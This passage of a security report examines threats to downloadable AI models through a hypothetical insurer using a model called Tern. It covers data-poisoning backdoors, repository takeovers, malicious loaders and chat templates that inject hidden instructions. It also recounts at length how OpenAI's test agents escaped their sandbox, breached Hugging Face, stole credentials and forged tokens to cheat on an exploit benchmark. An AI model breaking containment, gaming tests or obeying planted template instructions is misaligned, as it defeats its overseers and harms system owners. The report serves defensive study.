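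Kaneko's result limits what an attacker can do through training data alone. An attacker who uses poisoned labels to plant a secret rule needs the model to learn that rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the model can't learn it and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models correctly distinguished triggers from other lists 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. The other version combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides' models then did no better than chance on new lists, although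 the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples labeled as triggers or harmless, which an insurer that has just downloaded Tern would not have. In a further test, the defender got its examples from an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well, with some extra examples, when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but usually failed when it combined ten.

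Kaneko's limit applies to an employee or outsider who can poison Calder's data only by changing its labels. It doesn't apply to Calder itself or to an employee who can edit the finished weights, because either could use the cryptographic methods instead. So far those methods are mostly laboratory work, and simple poisoning has been enough to defeat the detection tools described above.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

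A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds two numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Each step has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. A wrong answer planted for x + y has no effect, because the user never asks the program for that sum.

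The same idea could protect the insurer if the right payout were a simple weighted sum of a claim's figures. The insurer could split the real claim into two random-looking ones, ask the model about each and add the answers. The researchers prove versions of this for tasks where the correct answers follow a nearly linear formula or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no tasks that depend on only a few features. The insurer would not need to see the weights. But Tern reads written descriptions of accidents, and no known formula splits a description into two random ones whose answers add up to the right answer. The researchers say the evidence that this could work for real models is preliminary.

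Simply adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers is less reliable. An attacker who controls the model can make it give the wrong answer for every input close to a chosen claim, so the average is wrong too.

### Insiders who interfered with real models

The best-known real case took place at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, Chen reports that the company confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern worked on the advertising technology team. According to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*, the company said its commercial AI products, including its large language models, were unaffected.

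Reports about the method and the damage were less reliable. Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* repeats online rumours that the intern had used malware from Hugging Face and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the figure exaggerated. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) still cited $10 million in damage in its headline.

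Much of the detail that came out later is disputed. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a notice that ByteDance sent to staff in November 2024. In it, the company accused the intern of writing and altering code in June and July of that year to attack the team's training runs, out of anger at how the team shared its resources. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, and a court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. The company's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix.

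The former intern says he used a program to stall or stop one other intern's jobs, about five times over ten days, because that intern had been doing the same to colleagues. He admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning". Five people, writing under their own names, allege far more extensive sabotage, lasting from March 2024 until the end of July. They say he first added random noise to the weights of a text encoder (the component that turns written descriptions into numbers) that another project needed for its training. Later, they say, he changed the software training a video model so that the model's errors grew instead of shrinking.

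Both sides agree that he interfered with training. Only his accusers claim that he altered weights. Neither side describes a hidden trigger in a model or says that ByteDance released a corrupted one. If the longer account is right, an intern used the access he had for his job to disrupt other researchers' work for about four months.

*北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家 (ITHome), reports a second Chinese case, Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. The court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. He had worked in a department that used AI to make short dramas.

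Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed a model's instructions without touching its weights. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The company said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It promised to publish the prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. In February that year, an xAI executive had blamed another employee for instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

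A company that runs its own service can quickly reverse a change like this for everyone, but a provider of downloadable models can't. If a Calder employee put a similar instruction into Tern's chat template, every insurer that had downloaded the altered copy would keep it until someone replaced it. But an insurer can open the template and read the instruction, which it can't do with a backdoor in the weights.

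None of these cases is a confirmed example of an established provider releasing weights it had deliberately corrupted. RAND's account of model manipulation includes none either. The lack of examples is weak evidence that this has never happened, because a model with a well-made backdoor would look uncorrupted.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Someone who finds suspicious behaviour in a released model may not be able to show that anyone put it there on purpose. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek has published, is an example. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's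 own service could not explain the difference.

This resembles a backdoor, because a word that has nothing to do with programming makes the code worse. But CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI models to follow the official political line, and training a model to treat certain subjects as undesirable may have affected its work on other tasks. Researchers have seen similar side effects elsewhere, when narrow training changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Another possibility is that the training examples mentioning those places contained poorer code.

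The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate. A rise of eight percentage points is small compared with the effects of the deliberate backdoors in the experiments described above, which often worked more than 90% of the time, but a provider that wanted to be able to deny tampering might prefer a small effect.

The same doubt could arise over Tern if the insurer found that it nearly always recommends paying claims from one garage. A Calder employee may have planted that rule in the training data. Or the garage may have sent honest bills for years, so that almost all its past claims were labelled "pay" and Tern learned to associate its name with payment. Either kind of data could produce this behaviour, and the weights don't record why anyone chose a label.

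To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would need to know who added the examples, when, and where they came from. In the ByteDance case, the intern admitted some interference and his accusers have published files that they say came from his own directory, yet the two sides still disagree about what he altered and why. The insurer would have less evidence, because Calder keeps the training data and the record of who changed it.

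## How outsiders get at models through the repository

An outsider may not need access to Calder's training data or its engineers' computers, because the insurer downloads Tern from the repository by name and runs whatever files it receives. An outsider can change which files the insurer receives by stealing Calder's login, registering a name that Calder has given up, publishing a convincing imitation or breaking into the repository.

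| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A password or access token with permission to write | Control of every model the account can change | The owner cancels the credential and restores the files |
| Reused name | An account name that its owner has deleted | Downloads by programs that still use the old name | The repository withdraws the name, or users pin their downloads |
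| Impersonation | A new account and a believable name | Users who mistake the imitation for the original | The repository removes the account, though the attacker can open another |
| Break-in | A flaw in the repository's own systems | The repository's credentials, and possibly many providers' models | The repository closes the flaw and replaces every exposed credential |

### Stolen publisher credentials

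Programs that upload models usually identify themselves with an access token, a long string that the repository accepts in place of a password. Anyone who holds a token with write permission can replace files without the second login step that protects many accounts. Developers sometimes leave tokens in code or data they publish, where strangers can search for them.

In December 2023 the security firm Lasso Security reported finding 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens exposed on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The tokens gave access to accounts at 723 organisations. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those extended to an organisation's repositories. Lasso's researchers could have replaced well-known models, including Meta's Llama 2.

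A thief with Calder's token can upload a corrupted version of Tern to the model's real address, under Calder's name and badge. An insurer that checks only who published the file finds nothing wrong. Calder can cancel the token and restore the earlier files, but copies already downloaded stay corrupt.

Hugging Face tightened the security of its access tokens in 2024, after it discovered unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company removed tokens belonging to whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It also improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, and planned to replace general read and write tokens with ones that have narrower permissions.

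Leaked tokens were still easy to find in 2026. OpenAI's technical report on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face describes two discoveries that required no flaw in the platform's software. In May, AI agents came across six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. In July, another agent found the credentials of 14 users in a single public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that all the accounts could write to the platform.

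### Names that change hands

Software usually requests a model by its account name followed by its model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that the same name can later lead to someone else's files, an attack it called "Model Namespace Reuse".

Suppose Calder closes its account. A stranger can then register the name and upload a model called Tern, and every program that still asks for Calder's Tern will receive the stranger's version. Moving the model to another account doesn't necessarily prevent this. If a larger company buys Calder and takes over Tern, the repository redirects requests from the old address to the new one. But if Calder's old account is later deleted and a stranger registers the name and uploads a model called Tern, that model replaces the redirect.

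The Unit 42 researchers found abandoned names of this kind in the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered some of the names, uploaded models containing their own code and deployed them from the catalogues. The code ran in both services and gave them access to the environment hosting the model. Google then began checking its catalogue daily for models whose original account had disappeared. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names vulnerable to the same attack.

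An outsider can register an account name that someone else has given up and upload a malicious model under it. Customers who get models through a cloud company's catalogue may never visit Hugging Face, and may assume that the company has vetted what it lists. Pinning a model to an exact version defeats the attack, because the outsider's repository doesn't contain the version the customer asks for, so the download fails. A hosting site could remove the problem for everyone by never reissuing a name.

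### Imitations of well-known models

An impersonator who doesn't have Calder's name can still fool somebody in a hurry with one that looks right. The largest recent campaign of this kind imitated Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, which an engineer might load to check that a server works. The attacker wanted servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency.

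The most popular of the 31 contained no model. If a user allowed the release to run its own Python code, the code installed a mining program, and some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The scanners that Hugging Face uses did not flag the release.

Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model-hosting platform, deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but within days the attacker had published 19 more repositories. When Antipov wrote at the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

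The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, 28,412 of them for that one fake. Pluto Security warned against reading this as the number of infected servers, since one machine can download a file many times and many users never allow the code to run. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

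Attackers may also inflate a model's download count, which users can mistake for evidence that others have run the model safely. In May 2026 a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared among Hugging Face's top trending repositories with more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the impersonator copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. In an earlier version of the report, HiddenLayer called the download count "likely artificially inflated".

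Other imitations reach very few people. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes one from March that had 108 downloads in three days before it was reported and removed. Publishing a fake takes so little effort that an attacker can try many names and wait for one to spread.

The insurer can protect itself by copying Tern's address from Calder's own website instead of searching the repository. A signature helps only if the insurer already knows which key is Calder's, because an impersonator can sign a fake with its own key.

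### Weaknesses in the repository's services

Besides storing files, a repository converts models between formats, shows previews of datasets and scans uploads. The programs that do this have to open files from strangers, and some have permission to alter or propose changes to other people's models.

An early example involves Hugging Face's conversion service, which was meant to make models safer to open. It turned pickle files into safetensors and sent the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate that an attacker could pose as the service's automated account. The attacker could then have proposed corrupted files to any owner who trusted that account and replaced the models of people who used the service.

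The July 2026 break-in also began with a service that opened strangers' files, in this case datasets. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also sold to the public, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The models had no direct internet connection, but they could get software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages and keeps copies.

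OpenAI had already seen warning signs. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable, OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights over it and took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began reaching the internet through Artifactory again, and they later exploited another previously unknown flaw in it.

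The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, in which the company concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. Many agents took part, and they left one another messages, tools and stolen credentials in Artifactory, so each could use what the others discovered. Early reports described a single agent working over a weekend, a version that breached.company later corrected.

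| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over an application on an outside cloud service and use it as a base |
| 10 | 1,135 | Agents look for ways into Hugging Face and find the 14 users' credentials |
| 11 | 7,677 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems and gain administrator rights |
| 12 | 3,892 | Agents explore the internal network, copy private data and reach source code |
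| 13 | 1,130 | Agents alter a private code repository, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |

The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They add up to 17,613, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600, and include only the actions its investigators could recover. The first recovered action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. Much of the count therefore covers preparation elsewhere.

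### From one dataset to administrator rights

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. The agents uploaded a dataset with settings that made the processing software return private files, including credentials, from its server. They then used a different flaw in the same software to run their own commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of the worker programs that prepare the previews.

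Those workers had little control over the company's other systems, but the agents found credentials on them that gave wider access. One belonged to a shared service account that had full administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers managed together) because of a configuration mistake. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level control in several clusters.

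The agents also found two keys that extended their access. Hugging Face used the first to sign identity tokens, the short-lived proofs of identity that its systems accept from users and programs. The agents could make valid tokens with this key, and they used one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The second key let them into the company's private network, where they could reach 181 enrolled devices. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the staff messaging system. noze argues that ordinary configuration mistakes did more than unknown software flaws to make the incident serious.

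Most of the agents' actions failed. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) found their behaviour cautious. Whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive command, they used a mode that only simulates the result. Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected parts of the attack, but nothing combined the warnings into an alert serious enough to prompt a quick response. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected the warnings.

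Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found while investigating a separate alert. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so the companies realised they were investigating the same incident, as Willison also recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This discovery depended on OpenAI getting in touch, which a hostile attacker would not have done.

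### Access, permission to change and actual change

News reports of break-ins tend to conflate reading a file, being able to alter it, and actually altering it. In July the agents got much further in reading files and gaining the ability to alter them than in altering them.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | Could they change it? | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' private data | Five datasets connected with security tests | Unclear | No change reported |
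| Dataset service's database | Contents read | Unclear | Nothing |
| Server clusters | Administrator rights | Yes | Started programs of their own with high privileges |
| Source code | Four private repositories downloaded | Yes | One private repository, in a draft that nobody merged |
| Published packages and container images | Already public | Only indirectly, through the source code | Nothing |
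| Public models | Already public | Yes, for any that the 14 users' accounts could change; otherwise unclear | Nothing found |

For the row on source code, the early public account needs correcting. In noze's summary of the July timeline, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate lines of work). According to OpenAI's later report, however, agents modified a private source repository on 13 July, opened a draft pull request and set off the automated system that builds and tests new code, which then contacted an outside address. Somebody closed the request and deleted the branch before the change reached any release.

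Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) with their expected hashes, which provides good evidence that they were untouched. The company first said that it had found no evidence of tampering with hosted models, and later that the intrusion had affected none of them. Both statements rest on its own investigation. OpenAI's outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's main findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined how the models had behaved. According to breached.company, the published accounts agree on the forensic evidence. A provider that kept hashes of its own files from before 11 July can check independently whether its models were changed.

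The agents were looking for test answers, and corrupting Tern would not have helped them find any. The fact that they left the models alone therefore doesn't show that Hugging Face's defences would have protected them. The published accounts don't describe any control blocking an attempt to alter a public model. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor might have used the same permissions differently.

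### What such an intruder could have done to Tern

If Calder's account had been among the 14, an agent could have replaced Tern immediately, and the change would have appeared in the repository's history under Calder's name. Administrator rights over servers are harder to assess, because the public reports don't establish whether the clusters the agents controlled could write to the storage that holds model files. If they could, an intruder might have swapped Tern's weights without logging in as Calder.

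Write permission on source code gives intruders a slower but broader way to attack. An intruder who got a change through or around review could have altered the programs that deliver models, display scan results or calculate hashes. A corrupted software package could have harmed users regardless of which model they loaded. The agents' draft got as far as running on the automated build system, and the next steps would have been a merge and a release.

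The agents made one substitution of this type, though inside OpenAI. They tricked Artifactory into storing a container image they controlled under the name of a trusted one, hoping that a machine in their test would run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. A machine that requested the trusted image by name would have received the agents' image, but would have rejected it if it checked the image against a hash recorded earlier.

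The same checks would protect the insurer against many changes to Tern, but not all. In the following table, the insurer has either pinned a version it obtained before the break-in or requires a valid signature from Calder.

| What the intruder does | Insurer with an earlier hash | Insurer that requires Calder's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the weights, code or chat template | Notices | Notices, if the signature covers every file |
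| Publishes a corrupt "new version" of Tern | Stays on the old version | Notices |
| Presents an old, genuine version with a known fault as the latest | Stays on its chosen version | May not notice, because the old signature is valid |
| Alters Tern's description, test scores or download count | Doesn't notice | Doesn't notice, unless the signature covers them |
| Corrupts the loading software | Doesn't notice, unless it has pinned the software too | Doesn't notice, unless it checks the software's signature too |
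| Alters a private draft that Calder later approves | Isn't affected until it moves to the new version | Doesn't notice |

These protections depend on where the insurer gets its information. An intruder who controls the repository's web pages can replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it so that they match. To detect this, the insurer needs a hash it recorded earlier or one Calder published elsewhere. An intruder can also delete a file's signature, and software that checks signatures only when they are present will still accept the file. A first-time customer who has neither an earlier hash nor a copy of Calder's key can't detect the swap with either method.

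Neither check would reveal that someone had read private files. If Calder stored confidential claims in a private dataset, an intruder could copy them without changing any published file.

### Getting an intruder out

Closing the flaws in dataset processing stopped the agents from getting in the same way again, but they had already taken credentials. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens.

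It was hard to work out what had been stolen because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that a full decoding revealed. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own servers.

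OpenAI had a similar problem inside its own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another internal model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. An intruder who has a signing key can leave the system and use the key to get back in until somebody replaces it.

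The agents also used other people's accounts outside Hugging Face. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had used exposed credentials for four accounts, each at a different service. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. Hugging Face had no control over these accounts, so each owner had to secure their own.

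### Outsiders with the powers of repository staff

A successful break-in can give an outsider much of the same access as a member of the repository's staff. Once the agents held the shared service account's credential, the clusters accepted their commands as they would an authorised administrator's. The identity tokens they forged were technically valid. A control that checks only whether a credential is genuine can't distinguish a thief from the rightful holder.

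The intruder gains the staff's powers over stored files but not Calder's knowledge of how it trained Tern, nor its signing key. These limits protect Calder only while it keeps its important work outside the repository. If its engineers store unfinished versions of Tern in a private repository and download them for the final tests, an intruder could alter a draft before Calder approves it. Calder would then sign the corrupted model itself, a result that otherwise takes a Calder employee to bring about. Something similar could happen if Calder built Tern on another provider's model and downloaded a corrupted copy.

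A dishonest employee of the repository could do the same things while attracting far less attention. The agents needed thousands of attempts, most of them unsuccessful, to discover which systems existed and which credentials worked on them. An administrator already knows this, and a few commands from the right account during working hours might look like maintenance. The mistake that gave one shared account control of several clusters gave the agents their biggest gain in power, and it would have given the same power to any employee able to use that account.

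Little is public about how Hugging Face limits its own staff. The company has advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 certificate, for which an outside auditor examined its security controls over a period of months, but a customer can't learn from the certificate who can alter a particular file. After the July break-in, Hugging Face announced stricter rules about which programs may start in its clusters and faster alerts at any hour. It also blocked programs in its clusters from reaching a cloud service that had supplied the agents with server credentials. These changes make it harder for an intruder to gain privileges, and some would hinder an employee with ordinary access, but none specifically limits administrators.

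Calder would need to know how many employees can write to the storage that holds Tern, whether one of them can do so alone, and whether a change made there appears in the history that Calder sees. It can't determine any of this from outside.

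## Malicious uploads and flaws in the software that loads models

A stranger who wants to harm the insurer can open a free Hugging Face account, upload a release called Tern and wait for somebody to download it, without breaking into the site or stealing Calder's password. The uploader starts with no users and no reputation, so the attack works only if people choose the file and software on their machines then acts on its contents.

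Opening a model gives an attacker several chances, because the loading software reads the configuration, fetches the weights, may run Python code that came with them, and uses the chat template to prepare each request. The software handles every release the same way, whether it comes from Calder, a thief using Calder's account, or a stranger.

### Where a release can do harm

Weights stored in a pickle file are dangerous because opening the file runs the instructions in it. PyTorch has a safe mode that accepts only the instructions needed to rebuild the weights, and version 2.6 made this mode the default. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2025, that let a specially made file run code even in safe mode. Version 2.6 also fixed that flaw.

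Malicious pickle files have been on Hugging Face for years, though fewer than the commonly cited figure of about 100 suggests. That figure dates from early 2024 and comes from research by JFrog, which examined one of the models in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. According to l33tdawg's (2024) summary of Ars Technica's coverage, most of the 100 looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog considered ten "truly malicious".

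Custom Python code is a separate danger, and Hugging Face's libraries prompt the user before running it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that if a model's configuration refers to custom code, the library stops and shows a message that names the file and suggests inspecting it. To continue, the user has to load the model again with the "trust_remote_code" setting switched on. The decision is therefore left to a user who may be in a hurry or may not understand the code. A user who agrees without reading the file lets a stranger run any program on the machine.

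A flaw in the loading software can take away the user's choice about whether to run custom code. The insurer's engineer might refuse all custom code and accept only safetensors weights, yet still run the attacker's program because the library runs it without requiring approval.

The chat template normally can't run programs, but it can add instructions to a conversation without the user seeing them. An agent that obeys these instructions may run a program.

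Storing the weights as safetensors solves the pickle problem but not the others. It also stops attackers from attaching a program to the end of the weights file, which they have done with GGUF because loading software doesn't read that part. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that the safetensors loader rejects any file that its tensors don't fill exactly.

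| Source of harm | Does safetensors stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Yes, unless the software opens a pickle from the same release instead | A safetensors file contains nothing to run |
| Program attached to the end of the weights file | Yes | The loader rejects the file |
| Custom code that the user accepts | No | The code is in separate Python files |
| Flaws that skip the user's consent | No, for the 2026 flaws described below | They involve the configuration or Python files |
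| Chat template | No | The template is in a separate text file |

### Flaws that skip the user's consent

In 2026, researchers reported several such flaws in Transformers and Diffusers, two of Hugging Face's libraries. Transformers is best known for loading language models, and Diffusers loads models that generate images, video and sound. Each flaw has a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws.

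| Library and flaw | What a malicious repository could do | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | Make the library download and run code from another repository | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with an optional add-on installed | 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | Save a Python file on the user's disk before the library asks | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | None by 1 September 2026 |
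| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827 | Run a Python file that the consent check overlooked | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0, on 30 April 2026 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | Run code added just after the consent check | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0, on 30 April 2026 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44513 | Run code from a second repository, or from a copy already on disk, without asking | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0, on 30 April 2026 |

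The most serious of the Transformers flaws involved kernels, small add-on programs that speed up part of a model's work. Transformers can download kernels from Hugging Face, and an internal setting determines which one it uses. The library copied settings from the downloaded configuration without checking whether an outsider should be able to control them. A malicious configuration could therefore point to the attacker's own repository, and the library would download and run the Python code there. The model then loaded as usual, with no warning or request for confirmation.

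Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reported it on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March. But the public catalogue didn't list the flaw until 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, the main public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine kernel repairs, with no warning that a stranger could run code on the user's machine. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads were still vulnerable versions.

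Users downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times between the flaw's introduction in August 2025 and the fix. That figure greatly overstates how many machines were at risk, because the attack also needed the optional kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. This requirement must have spared many ordinary users, but Pluto Security argues that it concentrated the risk, since the package is common on powerful servers that hold valuable data and passwords. Pluto Security doesn't report any real attack that used the flaw.

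Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, repeats a catalogue entry that lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, whereas Pluto Security traced the dangerous code to a change in 4.56.0. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later removes the flaw.

Another flaw let a model's configuration override the user's refusal to run custom code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) describes the problem in Transformers 5.2.0 with LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. The library replaced the user's setting with one from the model's configuration and passed it to a later loading step, so an attacker could use the configuration to allow custom code.

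The flaw that saved files too early left the code on disk even when the user declined to run it. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) warns that the library might later run the saved file while loading a model the user does trust, if that model uses the same storage folder. It advises users to inspect or clear the folder periodically.

### Checking one thing and running another

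The three Diffusers entries share a cause. The library first downloaded a model's configuration and checked whether it called for custom code. It then downloaded the remaining files, examined them again and decided what to run. Code that appeared only in the second step bypassed the check.

For CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, so a file could pass the check and still run. The release could also contain a working model, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything. Any stranger with an account could have used this flaw. Action1's *CVE-2026-44827* reports that demonstration code is public, so an attacker would not have to work out the method.

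To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository between the two steps, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in tests by Zaban and Shani. Hitting one chosen victim would be nearly impossible, but someone who controlled a popular repository could expect to catch a few of its many visitors. The flaw would therefore have been more useful to a dishonest provider or an account thief than to a stranger with no audience.

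Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026 and Mascellino to 1 May. The researchers had reported two of the flaws on 19 March, so the fix took about six weeks. The other entry, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants that another researcher reported.

Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in Transformers that affects users who have agreed to run custom code. In some cases the library checks one version of a repository but fetches the code from a newer one if the owner has changed it in the meantime. It prints a warning but still runs the new code. Suppose the insurer's engineer reads Tern's Python files on Monday, approves them and loads the model on Tuesday. Unless the engineer has pinned the version, the library may run unreviewed code that Calder, or a thief with Calder's password, uploaded overnight.

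Both research teams conclude that users should treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, whatever safety setting they choose. PyTorch's safe mode and the consent setting in Transformers failed for different reasons, but each let code through by a path it didn't cover. Pluto Security therefore recommends opening models in an isolated process that holds no important passwords.

### Chat templates that run code or change the question

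The danger of a chat template depends on the program that processes it. Jinja2, the templating language, has a restricted mode that stops a template from accessing the rest of the computer. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python, didn't use this mode. A malicious template could therefore run commands on the machine of someone who loaded the model and started a conversation. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, affected even people who had never used a pickle file. Version 0.2.72 fixed it in May 2024 by switching to the restricted mode.

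An attacker was still trying to exploit the same mistake in November 2026, when JFrog found the fake Llama model with a template written to escape in this way. ThreatRoundup notes that Transformers blocks the attempt, but that servers that process templates with ordinary Jinja2 don't.

A template can also do harm without escaping. Suppose a stranger compresses Tern and edits its template so that, whenever a claim names a certain garage, the template adds a line for the model saying that head office has already approved payment. The insurer's clerk sees the claim and the recommendation, but not the added line. The result resembles the garage backdoor an employee might train into the weights, but the stranger doesn't need training data, a powerful computer or knowledge of how Calder built the model.

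The security firm Pillar Security described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. In 2026 Fogel and colleagues measured how well such attacks work, using 18 models and four programs for running them. When the attacker's trigger appeared in a message, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Templates designed to make models include the attacker's web addresses succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models performed as well as before.

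These attacks work because models are trained to follow instructions, and the template puts the attacker's instructions where the operator's would normally go. A model that follows instructions more reliably may be easier to misuse this way. Düzgün reports that Fogel and colleagues also showed that a template can take over an agent's use of its tools. Their experiments used test models in a laboratory, and Düzgün found the method in real attacks on Hugging Face later that year.

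### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes security research as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. The scan also read 572,184 chat templates without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

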